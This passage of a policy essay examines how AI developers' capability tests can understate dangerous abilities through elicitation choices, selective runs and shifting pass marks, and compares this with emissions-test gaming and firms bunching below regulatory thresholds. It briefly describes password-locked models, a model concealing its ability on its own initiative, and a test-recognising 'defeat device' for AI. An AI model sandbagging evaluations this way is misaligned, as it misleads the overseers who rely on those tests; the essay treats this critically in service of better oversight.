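| Do the results suggest that an obligation applied? | Zvi reports that 3.1 Pro reached no alert thresholds beyond those that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached |

Zvi reports Google's position that its framework didn't require new tests, which is hard to reconcile with the rule and the size of the improvement. Puzzle scores provide little evidence about biological weapons, but they can still count under a rule that refers to performance in general. Google had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version of the mode, so the lack of a model card in February is notable.

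Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, which would fit Brown's argument about computing power. This became doubtful when Google released 3.1 Pro a week later. Gallagher infers that users had been running an unannounced model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now describes the mode as built on 3.1 Pro. Google may have wanted to keep an unreleased product secret, which would explain its silence but not its inaccurate answer.

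The duty to retest was therefore relevant, and Google at least failed to acknowledge it. The evidence that Google avoided safeguards is much weaker. Google says its additional tests confirmed the model was safe to launch, and the published summary for 3.1 Pro gives no sign of a newly crossed threshold. An outsider could not have known this on 12 February, and can't tell from the dates alone how hard Google's testers tried to find a dangerous capability.

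## Choosing tests and readings that make a capability look absent

A developer can test the right model at the right time and still get a reassuring result because of how it sets up the test. The developer chooses how many attempts and which tools the model gets, what score counts as dangerous, and which results to publish. Any of these choices can make the same model look less capable.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what a better-equipped user could get from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing configuration unless the testers report how they elicited those capabilities. It cites work by METR on tasks for AI agents, in which better elicitation changed some results much more than switching to a newer model did.

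### How much the set-up changes the score

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt at each task in its only AI-research test and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. AI Lab Watch's mid-2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes this case and also faults OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries. A single attempt may still be the fairer test when the user is a novice who can't tell a working laboratory protocol from a broken one.

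Tools and scaffolding have produced even larger differences. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several. Large gaps still occur with newer models. On a task in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's best speed-up of low-level code was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work, a mark the model passed only with the experimental scaffold.

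Two teams can also get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had scored it at 0.51. Anthropic scored the next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, so the gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, and thinks Anthropic should at least explain the difference.

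A small budget can also make a capability look absent. Long tasks use more tokens than short ones, so a cap cuts off the hardest attempts first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. One of its simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that in AISI's research, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), raising the budget from $5 to $10 per task raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%, and a serious criminal could easily spend more than that.

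But a bigger budget doesn't always help. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's scores varied by no more than 3.7 points across settings. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking exercises it failed, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget helped unevenly on the same set of hacking exercises and brought no meaningful improvement on defensive work. Readers therefore can't correct a low score by adding a standard amount. The developer has to raise the budget until the score stops rising, and publish the score at each budget.

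A cap may also have an innocent purpose. AISI itself limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks cyber ability over time, presumably because a fixed limit makes them comparable. Results under such a limit are fine for tracking a trend, but they are a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

Testing a model only with prompts and tools can miss an ability that further training would bring out. To study this, researchers "lock" models by training them to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews the results. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. In another study, prompting recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but for one of the locked models, only further training recovered it on a code-writing task. Because the locks were artificial, this research shows that prompting can miss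 an ability but not how often it does. Including further training in a trigger's tests matters most when attackers might get the model's weights.

Safety training can hide an ability too, because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as a model that doesn't know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that brings together large AI developers. Its account of good industry practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes testing versions of a model with weaker restrictions and potentially extra training in the dangerous skill. Anthropic tested several such versions of Opus 4.6, and for many dangerous-capability tests it used whichever version scored highest.

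All of these are weaknesses in the developer's test. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a different case, in which a model conceals its ability on its own initiative and the developer may be testing as hard as it can.

### Publishing one run out of ten

A developer can also run a good test many times and publish the result it likes. Suppose that a model's true success rate is 50%, and that a score of 45% or more counts as dangerous. With 100 independent questions, one run has a standard error of 5 points, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. (All the figures are invented.) A single run then falls below the line about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so is

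1 − 0.841^10 ≈ 82%.

If the developer publishes only the lowest score from its ten runs, that score will be about 42% on average. The average of all ten runs would fall below the line less than one time in a thousand.

Runs that reuse the same 100 questions aren't fully independent, so the effect would be smaller. But the developer can also vary the prompts, the scaffold, the saved version of the model and the choice of questions. Some of these changes also lower the true success rate, so the lowest score from ten different set-ups may mislead readers more than the lowest score from ten identical runs.

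This can happen without any dishonesty. A team that looks for bugs only when a score seems alarmingly high, then fixes them and reruns the test, will tend to end up with low scores, even if every fix was justified. A plan registered in advance or a rule to publish every run would limit this. Anthropic's practice for Opus 4.6 favored high scores instead, since it ran each of its tests of autonomous work 30 times and in most cases reported the highest score.

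### Whom the model has to beat, and by how much

Developers often compare a model with human experts, and the result depends on which experts they choose and the conditions those experts work under. Specialists with internet access, plenty of time and a bonus for good answers are hard to beat. The Frontier Model Forum lists these conditions among the factors that affect a baseline. It treats expert performance as a natural line for ruling out biological risk. If novices using the model perform well below experts on key technical tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains. The forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption is questionable when the threshold concerns novices, since mediocre advice could still help someone who knows very little.

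The pass mark matters as much as the baseline. Anthropic changed one of its pass marks in a trial where experts with biology PhDs planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus. In earlier rounds, it said an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important sign of rising capability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, so participants using the model now have to make far fewer mistakes for the result to count as that sign. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and advice from experts, it thought the new figure better represented the difficulty of turning a protocol into physical work.

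The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, because the group using it averaged 6.6 critical failures and would have missed either threshold. It could matter for a later model, since the group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose 1.8 before it saw the new scores. Participants also had three days with Opus 4.6 but four with Opus 4.5, so the apparent decline in helpfulness may partly reflect the shorter deadline.

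Another of Anthropic's trials shows the advantage of setting the threshold before the test. Anthropic preregistered two conditions for a test of creative biology: a significant difference between people with and without the model, and at least some participants who fully succeeded. Participants with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the graders broadly judged that no plan was likely to succeed. Readers can disagree with the second condition, but they know that Anthropic didn't add it after seeing the results.

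A pass mark also needs a rule for uncertain results. In the invented test from the ten-run example, suppose the line is 45% and the model's true success rate is 50%. If the obligation applies only when the developer is 95% confident that the model is over the line, the model must score above about 53%. It would do so in about one run in four, so the obligation would not apply in the other three. If the obligation instead applies unless the developer is 95% confident that the model is under the line, only a score below about 37% would prevent it from applying, which would happen in about four runs in a thousand.

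Developers have sometimes accepted the burden of ruling out a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

### From a score to "below threshold"

AI Lab Watch mainly complains that the developers publish scores and then announce that a model is safe without explaining how the scores show this. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its reasoning model o3 did well on one of four biology tests, and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it placed o3 below the threshold given these results, or what result would have put it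 above.

Google DeepMind's reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap. The company concluded that the model didn't "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended tests in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. "Consistently or completely" is also a demanding standard, since a model that sometimes helps with some stages could still be dangerous.

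The cyber assessments had the same problem. OpenAI judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research agent solved 70% of them without internet access. Anthropic treated performance on three simulated networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on them than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

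This critique neither shows nor claims that any of these models was over a threshold. The companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, perhaps because details about weapons are sensitive. But a company can state what score would change its mind without revealing how to make a virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers explain how they chose their pass marks and why a given score does or doesn't mean that an obstacle is gone. It also advises caution about negative results from simulated attacks, because the design of the experiment may have hidden the capability. So the critics and the Forum largely agree on what a good report should contain.

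### When a staff survey replaces the tests

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for AI research, which then meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The table gives some of the results from the model's system card.

| Task | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold at best with the standard scaffold |
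| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Build software that helps a weaker model play a text-based game | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Small research projects, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence, and based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about what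 the model could do. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the staff survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all of them had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked just as reassuring. Staff were told in the survey's opening line that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

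The follow-up is probably the clearest example of a reading that pushes the result down. Checking only the five respondents who gave worrying answers could lower the count of such answers but never raise it. Some of the eleven reassuring respondents may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody seems to have asked them. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. It learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no", and expected the company to correct its published account.

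Anthropic set no pass mark for the survey because it meant the answers to inform an officer's judgement, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most fields. Its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included a wider range of staff. It admitted that the case for ruling out the capability was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also promised to publish the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement.

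METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests rather than the survey, and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use can support the conclusion, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi similarly concluded that the release was correct but the process behind it was "breaking down".

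For future surveys, METR suggests more respondents, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

### Questions for any claim that a capability is absent

Published reports often leave some of these questions open. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares reports with the STREAM reporting standard, recommends that developers be more open where their reporting is limited. If a developer refuses to answer one of these questions, readers should be less confident in its claim that the capability is absent.

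- Did the developer test a version that rarely refuses, and did it train any version further in the dangerous skill?
- How many attempts, tokens and tools did the model have? Was its score still rising when the budget ran out?
- Could a realistic attacker afford a better set-up than the testers used?
- Which people did the developer compare the model with, and what help and how much time did they have?
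- When did the developer choose the pass mark, and has it changed since the last model?
- How many runs and set-ups did the developer try, and did it publish all of them?
- What result would have convinced the developer that the model was over the threshold?
- If the evidence was unclear, did the developer apply the obligation or wait for proof of danger?
- If staff or experts made the decision, could they express a small but serious chance, and did anyone check the reassuring answers as carefully as the worrying ones?

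## What emissions testing shows about gaming a test

Outsiders can rarely check how far a developer's test understated a model's ability. Cars are easier to check, because anyone can take a car that passed in the laboratory, drive it on a road and measure its emissions again. Road measurements have revealed that some manufacturers broke the law by installing software that made engines run cleaner during tests than in ordinary driving. They have also revealed that many others lawfully exploited leeway in the European test procedure, and that official carbon dioxide figures fell much faster than real emissions.

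### Volkswagen's software

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and cause lung disease. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they couldn't both meet the limits and attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test.

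American regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car followed a published pattern of speeds, which Volkswagen's software recognised. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back in other driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and added a check on the steering wheel's angle, which helped the software recognise the dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars as an update and told regulators it was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

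A small road study led to the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned it from West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car met the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the allowed amount.

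In a California regulator's laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted nitrogen oxides at about half the limit or less. Diesel cars usually emit more of these gases when the engine is cold, but the road tests began with warm engines, so a cold start couldn't explain the higher emissions on the road.

Road measurements can show that a test result is misleading long before anyone can show why. Thompson and colleagues didn't find the software. They suggested a technical reason for some of one car's emissions and limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for over 18 months and ran their own tests, while Volkswagen employees supplied data that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company in September 2015. By then Volkswagen had admitted to installing the software, as Yacobucci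 (2015) noted in a briefing for Congress.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, including some with larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue* reports discrepancies between test and road emissions in around 11 million vehicles worldwide. The main American settlements were $14.7 billion, $1 billion and $4.3 billion, which together come to about $34,000 for each affected American car. Euronews (2025) reports that the company had paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation by May 2025, when a German court convicted four former managers.

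### Truck engines and other earlier cases

In October 1998, before the Volkswagen case, seven manufacturers of heavy diesel engines settled charges that they had installed similar software in about 1.3 million engines. Together they held 95% of the American market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that the engines met the limits in a 20-minute federal test but emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the highway. The EPA found the problem in 1997 when it tested one company's engine. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998) dates the first of these engines to as early as 1988, so the practice may have gone unnoticed for about nine years.

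The manufacturers agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties, but denied having polluted illegally. Transport Topics' "EPA Betrayed Us" reports their claim that the agency had known about the matter. According to the Federal Register (1998), the government alleged that the manufacturers hadn't adequately disclosed how the engines' computers worked. The dispute was therefore about what they had told the regulator as well as what the engines did.

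In 1995 General Motors settled for $45 million over devices in 500,000 Cadillacs that increased carbon monoxide emissions when the climate control was on. Honda and Ford settled similar cases in June 1998. The 1998 settlements didn't end the accusations, even against companies that had signed them. Local News Matters reports that Cummins, one of the seven truck-engine makers, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices (the legal term for such equipment).

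### How the European test drifted away from the road

European carmakers could get official carbon dioxide figures below their cars' real emissions without using a defeat device. The European Union tested cars on a laboratory driving cycle that it had last amended in the 1990s, and in 2009 it set binding targets for each manufacturer's new cars based on this test. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), by the ICCT and a Dutch research institute, compares the official results with fuel use on the road. It defines the gap as the real figure minus the official one, divided by the official one.

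The table gives their estimates for the average new car, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The real-world figures are the official EU average adjusted for the gap found among German drivers who record their fuel use on the website Spritmonitor.de. The percentages are calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Official | Real-world | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
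| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

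Official emissions fell by 51 grams over the period and real emissions by 19, so more than 60% of the official reduction did not occur on the road. The binding targets probably helped reduce real emissions, which fell by only 4 grams in the seven years before 2008 and by 15 in the nine years after. But the gap between official and real emissions also grew faster after 2008. Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 grams two years early, when the average new car was emitting about 166 grams on the road.

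Drivers who volunteer their data may not be typical, but the results closely match those of a German survey designed to represent the population. Across 15 data sources covering about 1.3 million cars, the gap grew from about 8% to 39%. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives 4% for 2001 and 37% for 2016, so the starting point is less certain than the growth.

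Most of the growth in the gap seems to have come from choices that the test procedure allowed. Laboratories set the dynamometer to imitate air and rolling resistance, using figures the manufacturer supplied. Independent organisations measured higher resistance than manufacturers had reported, and one study attributed more than a third of the gap to the manufacturers' figures. Another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory, though the two estimates may overlap. Air conditioning stayed off during the test, and systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary saved more fuel in the test than on the road.

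Small tolerances can have a large combined effect when a manufacturer takes the favourable end of every permitted range, even if an inspector would find little to object to in any one choice. Suppose, for illustration, that ten such choices each lower the reading by 3%. The official result would then be 0.97^10, or about 74%, of what it would otherwise have been. Without those choices, the reading would be about 36% higher than the official result.

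Tietge and colleagues found that the gap between official and real-world fuel use rose sharply when manufacturers redesigned a model. Drivers' habits don't explain this rise, although *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review, confirms that they have a large influence on fuel use. A redesign requires new official figures, but the people who buy the car presumably drive much as before.

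Optimising for the test also put pressure on other carmakers, because a manufacturer with unrealistic figures could meet its target more cheaply than one with realistic figures.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had met one target and had several years before the next, so they had less reason to exploit the test further. They may also have run out of loopholes, or become more careful after the Volkswagen scandal. Sales of diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps, were falling too, though Tietge and colleagues find that this alone can't explain the plateau.

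### What the reforms achieved

The EU began using a new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The ICCT expected it to roughly halve the gap. CleanTechnica's *Europe’s Real-World/Official Vehicle Fuel Consumption Gap At All-Time High* (2017) reports that Peter Mock, who directs the ICCT's European work, also warned of new loopholes. Both predictions look about right.

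New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, so researchers no longer have to depend on volunteers. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the European Commission's first results showed a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels registered in 2021. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* says these results covered only 7.2% of that year's cars. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter data from about 8 million cars registered over three years and found that, excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap grew from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023. The German website gives lower figures for those years, of about 11% to 12%. Its figure under the old test was 37%, so the new cycle seems to have more than halved the gap, although it has been widening slowly since.

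Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge, show a much larger failure. Their real emissions exceeded the official value by 265% in 2021 and by 401% in 2023, when they were about five times the official value. The official formula assumes a far higher share of electric driving than owners achieve, so a carmaker can lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, even if buyers rarely charge them and the cars behave the same in the test as on the road. For all new cars except fully electric ones, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated real emissions fell by 1%.

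Carmakers benefited from this whether or not they intended it. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. newmobility.news' *PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Regulators who can measure a gap accurately still need political support to close it.

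For nitrogen oxides, the EU added road tests, which became mandatory for most new cars after September 2019. These tests let a car emit a set multiple of the laboratory limit, called the tolerance factor, to allow for traffic, weather and less precise instruments. With a hypothetical factor of two, both Volkswagens in the West Virginia study would have failed on all five routes. A factor that generous can catch flagrant cheating, but it also lets a careful manufacturer emit almost twice the limit.

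The choice of road also affects the result. On a long drive between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. A regulator that tested the car only on those stretches could have passed it.

When Mock called for a comparable on-road limit for carbon dioxide in 2017, none existed. Under EU law, the Commission is instead to study a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap between test and road emissions grows. This would discourage manufacturers from widening the gap but would leave the existing gap in place.

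National authorities in the EU must now also check official carbon dioxide values by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. These checks can cover the resistance figures that manufacturers supply, which otherwise receive little scrutiny. In the United States, the EPA added screening for defeat devices in September 2015. A settlement requires Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that exposed its cheating.

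The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had grown much less in the United States than in Europe. In *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, a release republished by Brave New Europe, Tietge calls this unsurprising because American regulators had long run independent tests of cars on the road. This is encouraging evidence for surveillance, but the two systems differ in other ways, so road testing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

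### From cars to capability tests

The table matches the parts of an emissions test with those of a capability trigger.

| Cars | AI models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Legal emissions limit | Capability threshold | Developers usually write their own thresholds, and write them in words |
| Published driving cycle | Evaluation | Developers choose different evaluations |
| Resistance figures and permitted tolerances | Attempts, token budgets, tools and prompts | Testers can measure a car's air resistance, but can't be sure they have found a model's full ability |
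| Ordinary driving | Use by a capable, determined attacker | Driving is common and easy to observe; attacks are rare and secret |
| Portable instruments and fuel meters | Outside tests and monitoring of use | Outsiders need the developer's help to test unreleased or rarely refusing versions |

Real-world driving is the part of emissions testing that is hardest to reproduce for AI. Millions of people drive, and nearly all of them burn fuel that can be measured. Hardly anyone tries to build a biological weapon, and those who do won't report how useful a model was. Outside testers therefore have to approximate real use by giving the model the tools, attempts and further training that a serious attacker could give it. Evidence from real use may come sooner for cyberattacks, because they are more frequent and victims sometimes notice them.

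Even then, AI evaluations have no common unit like grams per kilometre. A gap of 37% means the same thing for a small car as for a large one, whereas two evaluations may measure different skills on different scales. Regulators also had time to learn from cars' emissions on the road. The carbon dioxide gap had existed for at least 16 years when the EU introduced its new test cycle, and the damage was real but gradual. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence of a model's real-world capability could be an attack.

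An AI developer could build something like a defeat device by training a model to fail when it recognises a dangerous-capability test. There seems to be no public case of this. A model might also learn to recognise tests and underperform without anyone at the company intending it, which has no parallel in a car. Volkswagen's software relied on a published driving cycle to recognise the test, so varying tests and keeping them partly secret should help against both problems.

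Lawful optimisation looks like the closer parallel to what developers have done so far. A developer that allows one attempt per task, sets a small token budget or relaxes a pass mark usually breaks no rule, and can often give a sensible reason for each choice. The effects can add up, as they do in the ten-choice example. The history of the European test also suggests that developers will understate capabilities more as obligations become more expensive, since the gap widened faster once the targets were binding.

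This parallel has a limit too. A carmaker that wanted to get around the EU's targets had to game the test because it couldn't change the targets by itself. Most AI developers can rewrite their own thresholds, so they may have less need to game the test.

Investigators needed evidence of Volkswagen's internal decisions to prove fraud, but researchers found the carbon dioxide gap by comparing official figures with the same outside measure each year. An outside body could similarly test successive AI models with one consistently strong set-up and compare its scores with the developer's on the same tasks. If the outside scores rose much faster than the developer's, the developer's test would be missing a growing share of what its models can do, even if nobody at the company intended this.

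## How firms avoid thresholds in other kinds of regulation

Many rules apply only above a certain size, such as 50 employees or $50 billion in assets. Such a limit creates a notch, a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in cost. Some firms respond by staying just below the limit, and others by falsely reporting that they are below it. Both responses produce bunching, an excess of firms just below the limit, which researchers can often detect without proving that any particular firm avoided the rule.

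### How to measure bunching

Researchers count the firms at each size and compare the counts with an estimate of what they would have been without the rule. They usually make this estimate by fitting a smooth curve to sizes well away from the notch and extending it across the sizes near the notch. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), which studies purchasing by Colombian public bodies, uses two totals: the excess mass, which is the sum of observed minus expected counts just below the notch, and the missing mass, which is the sum of expected minus observed counts just above it.

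Suppose that a costly duty begins at 50 employees (all figures in the table are invented).

| Employees | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 106 | 110 | +4 |
| 48 | 104 | 124 | +20 |
| 49 | 102 | 168 | +66 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| 51 | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| 52 | 96 | 85 | −11 |
| 53 | 94 | 90 | −4 |

The excess mass and the missing mass are both 90 firms. This suggests that about 90 firms that would have had 50 to 53 employees appear in the data with 47 to 49. To compare studies, researchers divide the excess mass by the average expected count below the notch. Here that average is 104, so the result is about 0.87.

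The "expected" column is the weak point because nobody can observe the numbers it estimates. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that, within the range that firms bunch from, the data can't show what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold. If 130 firms would have had 49 employees anyway, the excess at that size falls from 66 to 38. Repeating the calculation where the rule doesn't apply is a useful check. *Discretion at the Margin* does this with types of contract that have no value limit, where the method should find no bunching.

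Even a clear excess doesn't show whether the 90 firms hired fewer people or only reported fewer.

### Fifty employees in France

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for the effects in French tax records from 1995 to 2007. The number of manufacturing firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees, while American data show no such drop. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed exactly that size for a second year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52.

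Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost from the distribution of firm sizes, which usually follows a power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the number of firms by about the same factor. France has more firms just below the 50-employee threshold than this pattern predicts, and fewer from there up to about 59 employees. Above that, the power law resumes at a lower level, which suggests that large firms also employ fewer people than they otherwise would, as if each worker cost more.

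Their main estimate, from 41,067 manufacturing firms in 2000, is that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly they assume returns diminish as a firm grows. About 2.9% of firms stay at 49 workers to avoid the rules. The total cost is about 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if they adjust fully. But beyond the wage, hiring the fiftieth worker costs only about a fifth of an average worker's annual pay, so a fairly small jump in cost can visibly distort the distribution of firm sizes.

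These estimates treat errors in the declared headcounts as random. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, tested this by rebuilding each firm's headcount from its payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form. The spike at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt counts. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain why firms that left out one employee became more common at a true size of 50, firms that left out two at 51, and so on.

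The declared number also seems to determine whether a firm meets its duties. The share of firms with a works council jumps from around 25% to 60% when declared size reaches 50, but practically doesn't jump when actual size reaches 50. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain that the legal headcount is complicated and that workers and unions can't get the information to calculate it. The declared figure is often the only one they can see, and firms face no real penalty for getting it wrong.

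Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, citing heavy fines, possible prison sentences and 2,190 inspectors, or about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. The heavy fines for false payroll records are a good reason to trust those records, but the misreporting seems to happen on the tax form, where understating headcount brings no such fines.

They also found that investment per worker rises just below 50, which they took as a sign that firms were replacing labour with capital. Understated headcounts could produce the same pattern, since a firm with 52 employees that declares 49 appears to invest 6% more per worker than it does. Other evidence for a real effect is harder to dismiss. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, finds that firms just below the threshold respond to new demand with less innovation. Garicano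 and colleagues also get similar cost estimates from payroll data, because the estimates depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms. However, Askenazy's team sees no break at 50 in such data.

Most of the spike probably comes from misreporting. Firms that under-reported went on to grow about as fast as the others, so the true economic cost is probably well below 3.4% of GDP. But this means many workers didn't get the works councils and profit-sharing that the law required.

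### Banks near the Dodd-Frank thresholds

American banks provide better evidence that firms really change their size. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, reports that banks bunched below $10 billion. At the time, banks above that threshold for four consecutive quarters had to run annual stress tests, which forecast their losses in a bad economy, and publish the results.

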